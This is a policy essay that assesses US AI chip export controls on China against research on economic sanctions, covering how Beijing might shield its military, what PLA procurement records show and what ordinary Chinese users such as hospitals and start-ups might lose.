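Sanctions researchers cannot say how much a given shortage of compute reduces AI capability. They usually study policy concessions, trade and economic growth, none of which closely parallels the relationship between compute and capability. AI developers can work around a shortage of chips by training their models on many answers from an American model, but Russia's arms makers had no similar way to make up for missing microchips.

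Researchers can still grade an outcome separately from the controls' contribution to it, as the UN project did for sanctions. For example, the controls could account for most of a six-month lag or very little of it. Under Pape's stricter test of attribution, the controls would have no proven success so far, but that would not show that they had failed. The selection bias that distorts success rates for sanctions is a smaller problem here because researchers have only one case to study.

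The record on shielding is more directly useful. If scarce chips go first to the laboratories that Beijing values most, the lag between the best Chinese and American models will understate the damage to other Chinese users of compute, such as universities, hospitals and small companies. To detect that damage, researchers would have to compare what ordinary users in each country pay for computing time and how long they wait for it.

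## Whether the shortage reaches the armed forces

The Chinese government probably values its armed forces at least as much as its leading AI laboratories, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA) may be among the last users in China to run short of chips. That would weaken the official case for the controls, which relies heavily on concerns about military AI. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first rule in October 2022, it said China was using advanced chips to produce weapons and make military planning faster and more accurate.

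### How Russia protected its strategic firms

The best evidence on whether governments shield important firms from sanctions comes from Russia after 2014. The United States and the European Union responded to the annexation of Crimea and the war in eastern Ukraine by freezing some Russian companies' assets and restricting lending to others. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) model a government that can protect strategically important firms at its own expense. They then compare how sanctioned firms and similar unsanctioned firms fared.

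The sanctioned firms fell behind in revenue, assets and employment, especially in industries that depended on Western services. In a 2016 version of the analysis, the estimated average losses were about a third of revenue, more than half of asset value and about a third of employees. But Ahn and Ludema found that strategic firms did better than other sanctioned firms, which is what their model predicts if the government was protecting them.

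Protection may even have outweighed the sanctions. *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost* (Nigmatulina, 2022) uses data on more than 600,000 companies. Western governments listed Russian firms at different times between 2014 and 2020, so the study could compare firms before and after their listing with unsanctioned firms. On average, sanctioned firms gained 35 per cent in capital and 21 per cent in revenue relative to the others. State subsidies, contracts and loans explain the result. The estimate for capital is 38 per cent in Nigmatulina's 2023 draft and 60 per cent for state-owned firms in another version.

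These gains are relative to unsanctioned firms, and the government may have funded them partly at those firms' expense. If a sanctioned firm shrinks from 100 to 90 while its peers shrink from 100 to 75, it gains 20 per cent relative to them.

The two studies disagree about whether sanctioned firms lost or gained on average. Ahn and Ludema covered a shorter period and included companies tied to sanctioned individuals, which Moscow had less reason to rescue. But both studies found that the state protected the firms it valued. *The Impact of Foreign Sanctions on Firm Performance in Russia* (Huynh, Hoang and Ongena) found a similar divide between industries. Sanctions left energy firms unaffected, while firms in other industries cut investment and research.

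A government can replace a foreign loan with its own money, but it can't replace a foreign machine part so easily. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western countries banned exports that had made up 36 per cent of the value of Russia's pre-war imports. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found that Russian imports of the banned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55 per cent. Purchases through third countries offset part of the loss, so total imports of these products fell by 27 per cent through 2023.

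Egorov and colleagues found that output at Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports fell by 14 per cent relative to other Russian firms, with similar declines among firms in the military supply chain. Because these declines are relative, they are compatible with the overall growth in missile production.

A government can shield a user from an export ban by giving it first claim on the goods that remain, which is easy if the user needs only a small share of them. Chip controls are also export bans, so China could protect its military this way even if other users run short.

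### What the Chinese military tries to buy

The PLA publishes some of its purchase requests so that commercial companies can bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to track underwater objects from sonar data, or to make and detect deepfakes.

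Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the military was experimenting. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. The published requests leave out classified purchases and don't show whether the military ever used any of these products.

Requests for American chips usually involve small quantities too. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a military laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they cannot tell from the documents how much of it the PLA uses.

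The largest published count comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Nvidia released the A100 two years before the H100, which gave buyers more time to acquire it, but its popularity also suggests that older chips are good enough for many military tasks.

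The National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2, awarded by far the largest contract, worth about $55 million. It was for a cluster of 474 nodes, or linked servers. WireScreen counts only the nodes, but if each held eight AI chips, a common design, the cluster would contain about 3,800 chips.

WireScreen's title overstates what its records can prove. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out that the records do not show whether restricted products reached the military. An Nvidia spokesperson told the magazine that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military. The 474-node contract alone is hard to reconcile with "a few dozen", if the nodes held AI chips and the supplier delivered them.

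The Chinese military is interested in both Chinese and American chips. According to BusinessWorld, a Reuters review of tenders and patents found that PLA-affiliated organisations were seeking and using Huawei chips. In November 2026 a congressional commission reported that China was trying to evade the controls to get better chips for its military, because Huawei's and other domestic chips still trailed American ones (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). The procurement records suggest that some units prefer Nvidia's products, but not that they depend on them.

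### What blacklisted buyers pay

Prices give some idea of how badly the shortage affects military-linked buyers. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). That is more than $60,000 per chip, about twice the price assumed earlier for a licensed H200.

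Renting was far cheaper. In January the university's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, and one of them cost 441,700 yuan. If the contract covered one server running around the clock, the price was

*441,700 yuan ÷ (8 chips × 5,110 hours) ≈ 11 yuan per chip-hour*

That is about $1.50, less than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for an hour on the less capable H800. A university that had been blacklisted for 25 years was therefore renting some of the best chips in China at an ordinary price.

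Other buyers had more trouble. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. The 374 firms in this trade included single-employee companies that existed only to bid on contracts from one blacklisted customer. Some military units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so the purchase would look domestic.

### How small a share the military needs

The following example shows how much of China's computing power the armed forces might need. The 16-chip laboratory and the 474-node cluster come from real tenders, but the numbers of laboratories and units, and the number of chips in each node, are assumptions. The last column uses Epoch AI's median estimate that China had about 1.86 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025.

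| Task | Assumed quantity | H100s | Share of national stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and modelling | 100 laboratories with 16 chips each | 1,600 | 0.09% |
| Planning and intelligence | 500 units with 8 chips each | 4,000 | 0.22% |
| Large simulations | One cluster of 474 nodes with 8 chips each | 3,792 | 0.20% |
| Total for these tasks | | 9,392 | 0.5% |
| Training a frontier model | One cluster | 100,000 | 5.4% |

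The first three tasks together need about 0.5% of China's chips. If the controls cut China's stock by 90%, the military would still need only about 5% of the remaining chips for these tasks.

Protecting the military would also barely affect other users. Suppose China would have had 4 million H100-equivalents without the controls, and is now 53.5 per cent short of that. If the military gets all 9,392 of the chips it wants, everyone else's shortage rises to 53.6 per cent. Shielding Russian companies required large subsidies and loans, whereas Beijing could shield the PLA from a chip shortage without civilian users noticing.

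Actual military needs could be several times larger than assumed here, since classified projects don't appear in public tenders. But even ten times as many chips would be only 5 per cent of the stock. The conclusion changes only if the military trains its own frontier models or needs far more computing power in a war.

### Three military uses of AI chips

The controls could affect chips inside weapons, computers for planning and intelligence, and frontier models that the military adapts. They are unlikely to have much effect on chips inside weapons, because a drone or missile needs a small, low-power processor, whereas an H100 can draw 700 watts. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes a PLA request for a robot dog with an Nvidia chip, but a processor that runs on a robot's battery falls far below the thresholds for AI chips. Limiting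 these weapons would require controls on cheap electronics, which Russia kept obtaining for its missiles.

Planning and intelligence computers use restricted chips, so the controls can make these computers more expensive and delay individual projects. The upgrade to the Tianhe-2 supercomputer was two to three years late after Intel lost permission to supply it. But the military needs few such machines in peacetime and can often rent time on somebody else's. WireScreen describes a PLA contract worth about $2.8 million with Paratera, a commercial computing company. Under such a contract, the chips stay in an ordinary Chinese data centre and the military submits its work remotely, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

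The national shortage could matter more in a war. If the 500 units in the example needed a hundred times as much computing power to process sensor data and run planning software, they would require 400,000 H100s, more than a fifth of the stock inside China. Beijing could take over domestic commercial data centres, though civilian services would suffer. It could not count on the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, because foreign operators could cut off access. Domestic supply is therefore a better guide to China's wartime computing power than a total that includes rentals.

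The controls have the best chance of affecting the military through frontier models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial laboratories, rather than the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models, which the PLA then adopts. One unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract information and analyse flight paths. A cyber training range in Anhui province had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and be capable of "intelligent attack". In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

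If the controls delay the best Chinese models, they also delay the military systems built on them. The PLA cannot adapt a model before someone has trained it, so

*military lag = commercial capability lag + time needed to adapt the model*

If Chinese commercial models lag by four to eight months and the PLA needs another three to six months to adapt them, it would be using models seven to 14 months behind the American frontier. The PLA would be less far behind the American military, which also needs time to adopt new models. Probasco and colleagues warn that American companies' lead in AI does not guarantee that the American military will make better use of the technology.

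Many military tasks don't need the latest model. The laboratory that requested 16 H100s planned to use DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. DeepSeek-70B is probably a version of Meta's open Llama model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1 model. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits in the memory of two H100s. Once such a model is public, chip controls cannot remove the military's access to it.

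The controls are more likely to limit hacking, since small differences between models can decide whether an attack works. In the British and American governments' tests, Kimi K3 completed far fewer steps of a simulated network attack than the best American models. Better access to chips might help Chinese developers close that gap, although distillation could also help.

### The argument for controlling every buyer

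Chinese policy encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian companies and universities, a strategy called military-civil fusion. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published a few months before the first chip rule, gave the standard argument for controlling sales to the whole country. The PLA often buys ready-made AI systems from private companies and universities, which also buy American-designed chips. Restrictions on military users don't easily reach these suppliers, so CSET recommended controls based on the products' technical characteristics.

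The procurement records support this argument. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its H200s and rented computing power from Chinese suppliers that had easier access to the chips. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed partners in China have won contracts since 2022 with institutions that Washington had blacklisted for their military ties. The records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products, but an American exporter would struggle to trace a chip after two or three resales inside China.

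The objection is that a countrywide rule gives up the main advantage of targeted sanctions. In the example above, about one in 400 of the chips China would have had without the controls would go to the military, and the rest would go to companies, universities and hospitals. If Beijing shields the military, the rule also hurts these users before it hurts the PLA.

Military ties are also too common in China to be a precise test of who is dangerous. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counted 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Its examples of purchases and tenders include hardware for a medical AI platform at Peking University and for the remote control of a container terminal. It flags the medical platform partly because of the university's "indirect ties" to the defence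 industry. Either institution could pass its technology to the military, but that doesn't make the medical platform a military project.

Defenders of the controls can reply that counting the military's own chips is the wrong measure, because the PLA benefits from models that civilian companies train. This is a good reason to restrict the large clusters that train frontier models, but it hardly justifies refusing a hospital eight chips. That refusal would have little effect on China's best models, and the PLA could find eight chips elsewhere.

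A limit on cluster size would keep the controls partly targeted. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets such a limit for data centres abroad, since it applies when Chinese companies receive the equivalent of about 760 H100s or more. Most of the military-linked contracts described here are for eight to 24 chips, far below that threshold, so the rule is better suited to slowing frontier training than to stopping a PLA laboratory from renting a server. It also doesn't cover providers such as Paratera that rent out chips inside China.

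### Where shielding carries over

The finding about shielding should carry over to the chips that the armed forces use directly. The PLA needs so few chips that favouring it would be easier for Beijing than rescuing a bank was for Moscow. The procurement records show that military buyers kept trying to buy chips, but not that Beijing gave them priority. Some units look for eight-chip servers through shell companies and sometimes fail to find them, so they don't seem to have first claim on the national supply. Beijing may meet more urgent needs through classified channels, or it may leave most units to compete with other customers.

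Beijing can't shield the military from a delay in frontier models in the same way, because it can't reserve a model that no Chinese laboratory has trained. It can only give the leading laboratories more of the available chips. That takes far more computing power than supplying the PLA's own servers, and most of it would have to come from civilian users with less political influence.

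## What ordinary people in the target country lose

Most researchers who have looked for harm to civilians under sanctions have found it. *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, a survey by the economist Francisco Rodríguez, covers 32 statistical studies of living standards, and 30 of them report damage to incomes, health or human rights. But the studies share a problem that weakens this evidence. Governments impose sanctions on countries that are at war, badly run or already in decline, so people there might have grown poorer even without sanctions.

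### Incomes and poverty

*The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2014) compared years with and without sanctions in 68 countries between 1976 and 2012, allowing for war, repression and the type of government. UN sanctions cut annual growth in income per person by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Embargoes on nearly all trade cut it by more than 5 points, about as much as a civil war. American sanctions cut it by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

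The two economists also tried to separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the crises that led to them. For comparison, they used thirteen countries that had faced draft UN resolutions vetoed by one or two permanent members of the Security Council, and growth in those countries did not fall significantly. The test is clever, but the comparison group includes Britain, France and Israel, which have little in common with sanctioned countries such as Haiti or Liberia.

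*The Economic Effects of International Sanctions* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) compares sanctioned countries with a more suitable group, countries that senders had threatened but not sanctioned. It finds that sanctions lowered GDP per person by 2.8 per cent over the first two years, and that GDP per person did not recover within three years of the sanctions ending. Other estimates vary widely. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) reports that one study of more than a thousand sanctions put the loss at 0.4 per cent, with no long-run effect. The final version of Neuenkirch and Neumeier's study implied a loss of 25.5 per cent over ten years of UN sanctions. The 2.8 per cent figure is the most credible of these, because Gutmann and colleagues checked that the decline had not begun before the sanctions.

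Chip controls would count as mild sanctions under Neuenkirch and Neumeier's classification, which defines American sanctions as mild if they withdraw aid, ban loans or restrict "the sale of specific products or technologies". In their study, mild American sanctions cut growth by 1.3 percentage points a year, while harsher ones had no significant effect. It would be a mistake to apply the 1.3-point figure to China. Neuenkirch and Neumeier suspect that lost aid explains it, and China does not depend on American aid. The result also disappeared in some of their checks.

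To study poverty, the same economists matched sanctioned countries with similar unsanctioned ones and compared their poverty gaps:

*poverty gap = share of people below the poverty line × their average shortfall, as a percentage of the line*

*The impact of US sanctions on poverty* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2016) found that the poverty gap was 3.8 percentage points larger in countries under American sanctions. The poverty gap is the average shortfall below a poverty line, as a percentage of that line, counting people above it as having no shortfall. The paper uses a line of $1.25 a day, adjusted for local prices. If a fifth of the population lives on $1 a day and everyone else is above the line, each poor person falls 20 per cent short and the poverty gap is 4 per cent. An earlier version, *Always Affecting the Wrong People?* (2015), reported increases of 3.1 points for mild sanctions and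 6.4 for harsher ones. The 6.4 figure is based on only 23 yearly observations, since few sanctioned countries publish good poverty data. Almost nobody in China now lives on less than $1.25 a day, so the poverty gap would not show the harm from a chip shortage, even if that harm were large.

### Deaths

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) makes the largest claim about harm, using data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It compares death rates in sanctioned and unsanctioned countries, giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones in income, schooling, democracy and other respects. It reports that sanctions raised deaths by 8.4 log points, or about 8.8 per cent, among children under five, and by about 2.4 per cent among people aged 60 to 80.

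The timing supports the view that sanctions raise death rates. Death rates in the two groups did not differ significantly just before sanctions began. Infant mortality then rose by 5.9 log points in the first three years of economic sanctions, by 8.3 in the next three and by 10.0 after that. Rodríguez and colleagues also checked the result using votes in the UN General Assembly, because the United States and the EU are more likely to sanction countries that vote differently from them. This check works only if a government's foreign policy has no other connection with its people's health. But governments hostile to the West may also manage their economies badly, and the study can control for only some economic policies.

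Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that unilateral sanctions caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 per cent interval 367,838 to 760,677), about five times the number of battle deaths. They equate this to 3.6 per cent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, which implies that those countries had about 15.7 million deaths a year, more than a quarter of the world total. That number is hard to reach without counting China, which has been under American and European arms embargoes since 1989. If China is included, much of the estimated toll may come from applying an average effect to a country where those embargoes can hardly have changed the death rate.

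Researchers also disagree about whether UN or American sanctions do more harm. *Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) found that UN sanctions reduced life expectancy more than American ones did in a sample of 98 poorer countries, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues found that American sanctions raised death rates more.

| Outcome | UN sanctions | US sanctions | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
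| Annual growth per person | 2.3–3.5 points lower | 0.5–0.9 points lower, but not in every check | Neuenkirch and Neumeier |
| Life expectancy | 1.2–1.4 years lower | 0.4–0.5 years lower | Gutmann and colleagues |
| Death rates | No significant effect | Higher in six of seven age groups when unilateral | Rodríguez and colleagues |

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. The mortality data run to 2021, so they include more of the recent, narrower UN sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that public scrutiny restrains the Security Council, while the US government sometimes wants living conditions to worsen and can use the dollar's role in banking to spread the damage. They also warn that their result for UN sanctions does not rule out a substantial harmful effect.

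Chip controls are American, unilateral and economic, the combination that the mortality study links most strongly to deaths. But those labels cover both a ban on buying a country's oil and a limit on the speed of one type of processor it can import. The study's average reflects the kinds of sanctions that were common in its data, few of which resembled chip controls.

### Venezuela and the missing comparison

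Economists disagree sharply about how much sanctions hurt Venezuela. Its economy began to collapse in 2013, and more than eight million people have left. The United States imposed economic sanctions in 2017. In *From Collective Punishment to Constraints on Authority*, Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles (2026) reject the view that sanctions contributed significantly to the disaster. They argue that most of the fall in income came before the sanctions and that the economy did not shrink any faster after them. In *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, Rodríguez calls both claims false and adds that, even if they were true, the argument would not account for the price of oil.

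Estimates of the harm from sanctions need to account for oil prices. Suppose income falls by 10 per cent a year both before and after sanctions, so the sanctions look harmless. If oil prices crashed in the first period and recovered in the second, the economy should have stabilised, and the sanctions could account for most of the second decline.

In a second reply, *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis* (2026), Rodríguez calculates that Santos and colleagues' projections imply Venezuela's GDP would have fallen by 98 per cent without sanctions, to $107 per person, lower than any figure on record. If that calculation is right, it discredits the projections but does not show how much damage the sanctions did. Rodríguez has disclosed work as an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela, which gives him a stake in the dispute.

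The same three critics have since used local data. In *Identifying Economic and Migration Effects of US Sanctions*, Morales-Arilla, Santos and Partipilo Cornielles (2026) reason that if sanctions did their damage through the oil industry, it should be visible in the municipalities that produce oil. Looking there is a good way to detect lost oil jobs but a poor way to detect lost public spending, because oil revenue paid for services all over Venezuela and a cut would have hurt every municipality.

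### How Iraq's child-mortality figures misled both sides

Economists who disagree about Venezuela can at least use roughly the same figures, but the most influential figures on child deaths in Iraq under sanctions were false (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*). Reports of mass child deaths were easy to believe because Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food before the 1990 embargo.

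In 1995 researchers reported on a small survey in Baghdad whose field staff came from the Iraqi government. It suggested that deaths before age five had risen from 33 to about 245 per 1,000 births, and the researchers estimated that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When interviewers went back in 1996 and 1997 with foreign supervisors, many mothers did not confirm the deaths recorded in the first survey, which had also counted some miscarriages and stillbirths as child deaths. One of the original researchers published a more cautious letter, but it attracted little attention.

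In 1999 the UN children's agency, Unicef, ran a much larger survey of 24,000 households in the centre and south of Iraq, again with government interviewers. An independent panel found no problems with it. Unicef estimated that child mortality had risen from 56 per 1,000 in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Its director said that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

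After the 2003 invasion, three large surveys asked Iraqi women about every child they had borne. All three found child mortality of around 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s, with only a slight rise in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the Unicef survey to get the embargo lifted. Opponents of the war had cited the Unicef survey as a warning of what an invasion might do to children, and Tony Blair relied on it in 2010 when he told the British inquiry that removing Saddam had brought the rate down from 130 to 40.

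The UN quietly revised its estimates in 2009, but the earlier account still appears in the medical literature. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) describes large increases in Iraqi infant mortality. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a study of Iraqi data from 2000, gives two incompatible estimates of the extra deaths: 380,000 to 480,000 between 1991 and 1998, and no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996.

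Even after the correction, the embargo may have done harm. Child mortality was falling in neighbouring countries, so a flat rate in Iraq could include many preventable deaths. However, Iraq's progress in reducing child mortality had already slowed in the early 1980s, during its war with Iran, and its food rations probably kept some children alive in the 1990s.

Researchers studying chip controls have reason to be equally careful about who supplies the numbers. Saddam Hussein wanted the world to see Iraqis suffering under sanctions. Beijing may want to exaggerate the harm from chip controls when it asks Washington for relief, and to hide it when it wants to look self-sufficient. Nvidia benefits commercially if the controls seem futile. Prices in signed contracts are safer evidence than public statements from Beijing or Nvidia.

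### Whether narrower sanctions do less harm

The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions* makes the strongest claim for targeted sanctions, stating that no targeted UN measure caused serious humanitarian harm. Growth figures are consistent with this claim. Neuenkirch and Neumeier found that mild UN sanctions cut growth by 1.7 percentage points a year, moderate ones by 3.4 and severe ones by 5.3.

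Even the 1.7 figure is doubtful, because mild UN sanctions are mainly arms embargoes and travel bans on leaders, neither of which would obviously shrink a national economy. Sanctions may frighten investors away by marking a country as unstable, as Neuenkirch and Neumeier propose, or some of the damage may have come from the conflicts that led the Security Council to act.

Gutmann and colleagues found that sanctions did less economic damage after the Cold War, and they link this to the spread of targeted measures. But unilateral American sanctions also fell from 79 per cent of the sanctioned years in their data during the Cold War to 47 per cent afterwards. Since they found that American sanctions did much of the damage to consumption and foreign investment, this shift could explain part of the decline in damage.

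Narrow measures can also have broad effects when combined. The Swedish Red Cross' *Civilian wellbeing and humanitarian access in the context of targeted sanctions* (2022) notes that senders often impose several kinds at once, and that some observers have likened the combined measures against Syria to comprehensive sanctions. In Sudan, it found no direct effect on overall humanitarian conditions when UN sanctions began, probably because large amounts of aid arrived at about the same time. That aid may have offset harm caused by the sanctions.

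Narrow sanctions block less trade than embargoes, so they probably hurt civilians less. How much less depends on which goods they block and how many other measures are in force.

### How the harm reaches a household

Sanctions affect ordinary people in several ways, most directly by reducing their income. When a country cannot sell its exports or borrow abroad, it earns less, companies cut jobs, and families spend less. In Gutmann and colleagues' study, growth in investment dropped by 5.1 percentage points in the second year of sanctions, and financial sanctions did the most damage to GDP.

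Chip controls make one input scarcer and more expensive, but they don't stop China from exporting or borrowing. If Chinese organisations spent $100 billion a year on AI computing and the controls doubled its price, buying the same amount would cost another $100 billion, or 0.5 per cent of an economy worth about $20 trillion. That would be a one-time drop, whereas a comprehensive UN embargo takes more than 5 percentage points off growth year after year. The estimate leaves out any losses from Chinese companies adopting AI more slowly, which could be larger.

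The second route is lost public revenue, which forces a government to choose what to cut. Peksen (2022), in *International Sanctions against Violent Actors*, finds that sanctioned leaders tend to protect their key supporters, as North Korea's do with luxury goods and better salaries, and are much less likely to spend more on health or poverty programmes. But Pintor and colleagues describe how Haiti and Cuba kept infant mortality falling under sanctions by giving extra food to vulnerable groups and promoting breastfeeding.

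Beijing's tax revenue depends very little on Nvidia's chips. The controls give Beijing a reason to spend more on subsidies for domestic chipmakers, and that money could have gone to rural clinics. But Beijing is choosing how to spend a growing budget, which is very different from the position of a government that has lost its oil income.

Shortages of medicine and food do the most direct harm. Sanctioned countries run short of foreign currency, importers cannot pay, and prices rise. *Assessment of the Effects of Economic Sanctions on Iranians' Right to Health*, a review of earlier research, reports that Syria had difficulty importing essential medicines it did not make itself, and that Cuba lost access to raw materials for its own drugs. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health* reports that patients with multiple sclerosis in Iran had to pay more out of pocket. The chip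 rules don't restrict food, medicine or ordinary medical equipment, so any harm to health would have to come through the services that use AI chips.

On paper, most sanctions exempt medicine and food. Overcompliance often defeats the exemption, because a patient needs a willing seller, shipper, insurer and bank, and any of them can refuse. After American sanctions on Iran returned in 2018, the Swedish company Mölnlycke stopped selling there despite the exemptions, and Iranian children with a rare blistering disease lost the dressings they depended on. Britain, France and Germany set up a company, INSTEX, to process humanitarian trade that banks refused to handle, but it completed only one transaction in four years.

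A similar problem could arise at foreign data centres. If the November 2026 rule's limit of about 760 H100s counts all of a centre's Chinese customers together, 95 customers with eight chips each would reach it. An operator close to the limit would have good reason to turn away small customers, who bring in little money and require the same checks as large ones.

Inside China, where reselling American chips is legal, the fear of fines matters much less.

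### Where a chip shortage could hurt civilians

The limited evidence on prices is mixed. Smuggled chips have sold for 28 to 106 per cent more than the manufacturer's price, a heavy burden for small buyers. Yet Northwestern Polytechnical University, despite being blacklisted, rented H200s in January 2026 for about $1.50 an hour. If other customers could get that price, the shortage added little to what small users paid to rent chips. One contract is not enough to establish this, and a listed price does not help customers who cannot find an available machine.

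University researchers need far fewer chips than companies, but they also have less money. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and institutes cost an average of about $30,000 each, close to an ordinary price. These records include only completed purchases, so they leave out laboratories that gave up or never applied for the money.

Start-ups are more exposed to higher computing prices because computing can be one of their largest costs. If it makes up 40 per cent of a start-up's spending, a 50 per cent price rise increases its total spending by 20 per cent. A large internet company can spread the extra cost over its other businesses or use chips it stockpiled earlier.

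The loss is easiest to measure for people who play video games, though it doesn't affect anyone's health. The October 2023 rule exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, but only if they scored below 4,800 TPP. Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300. Nvidia then released a Chinese version, the 4090 D, which scored about 4,700, so Chinese players who bought it got about 11 per cent less processing power.

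Hospitals matter more. Take a hospital that rents eight H200s around the clock to help read its scans:

*8 chips × 8,760 hours × $1.50 ≈ $105,000 a year*

If a shortage doubled the price, the hospital would pay another $105,000, or about 53 cents a scan at 200,000 scans a year. A large city hospital could easily afford this. A county hospital is at greater risk if it cannot find a machine to rent at any price, or if its supplier serves bigger customers first.

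People who use AI services may experience the chip shortage as waiting rather than higher prices. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks because it was short of server capacity. Its R1 model had just become popular worldwide, so it might have run short even with unrestricted access to chips. Chinese users also lack lawful access to many of the best American models, but that is because American companies refuse to serve them and Beijing blocks many foreign services, not because of the chip rules.

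### Why missing evidence is not evidence of safety

None of the studies of growth, poverty and mortality described here could have detected harm from chip controls, because their data end between 2011 and 2021 and the first rule came in October 2022. Research on the controls has mostly measured chips, patents, company accounts and model scores, which would not reveal harms such as a patient's late diagnosis.

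That patient probably wouldn't show up in national statistics either. Suppose the controls delayed medical AI that would have saved 1,000 lives a year. China records about 11 million deaths a year, so the delay would change the total by less than 0.01 per cent, which is far too little to notice.

This can happen even under severe sanctions, as it did in Iran. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, observes that Iranian life expectancy had no clear break when sanctions changed. A study of 28 health indicators over 20 years likewise found no stable effect on many of the main causes of death, but it found repeated pressure on the supply and cost of medicine and on the continuity of treatment. Majdzadeh argues that researchers should monitor these earlier signs because life expectancy falls only after the harm has happened.

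Rental prices, waiting times and hospitals' failed tenders could be early signs of harm from chip controls. Chinese institutions publish many of their tenders, so researchers could monitor some of these signs without Beijing's help.

### Open models and growing dependence

Open models limit what civilians lose. A Chinese school or clinic can download a strong model for free and run it on a few chips, including ones made by Huawei. If the best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by four to eight months, the lag makes little difference for drafting a letter or summarising a medical record. Open models spare their users the cost of training, but they still need chips to run, so they don't relieve a shortage of chips for serving users.

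The harm could grow as public services come to rely on AI. If the price of computing doubles, a hospital's costs rise by 1 per cent when computing makes up 1 per cent of its budget, and by 10 per cent when it makes up 10 per cent. A hospital that has used AI to read scans for ten years may also have trained too few radiologists to do the work without it, and could not quickly make up the shortage if it lost access to computing. Iraq was vulnerable in 1990 for a similar reason, because it had come to import most of its food.

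Chips that a hospital already owns keep working for years, whereas food runs out within weeks. The greatest risk is therefore to services that rent their computing from abroad, because they could lose it suddenly. By the time hospitals depend on AI chips, Chinese factories may also be making many more of them. Harm to civilians will grow only if their dependence on AI grows faster than the domestic supply of chips.

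### Exemptions for medicine and for shopping

Humanitarian exemptions from sanctions are based on what people need. In December 2022, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts the payments and goods needed for humanitarian work from all its asset freezes. The Council acted because aid groups were having trouble paying staff and suppliers in sanctioned countries.

The chip rules instead exempt uses that the sender considers safe. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department exempted the systems of online retailers and social media companies because those systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The gaming exemption has a similar rationale, and neither exemption depends on how much Chinese people need the product.

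Oddly, the rule exempts companies that recommend products or short videos, but AsiaOne's account of it mentions no exemption for hospitals or universities. Most hospitals would escape the limits on renting chips abroad anyway, because they need far fewer than 760 H100s. But this protection is accidental, and it would not cover a national health service that ran all of its AI in one large foreign data centre, or help a hospital that wants to import its own restricted chips.

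Exemptions also favour organisations that can prove they qualify. ByteDance can hire lawyers to show a data-centre operator that its computing falls within the rule, but a county hospital probably can't, and the operator may not think the hospital's business is worth the paperwork. Iranian patients had the same problem when banks and suppliers refused sales that the law allowed.

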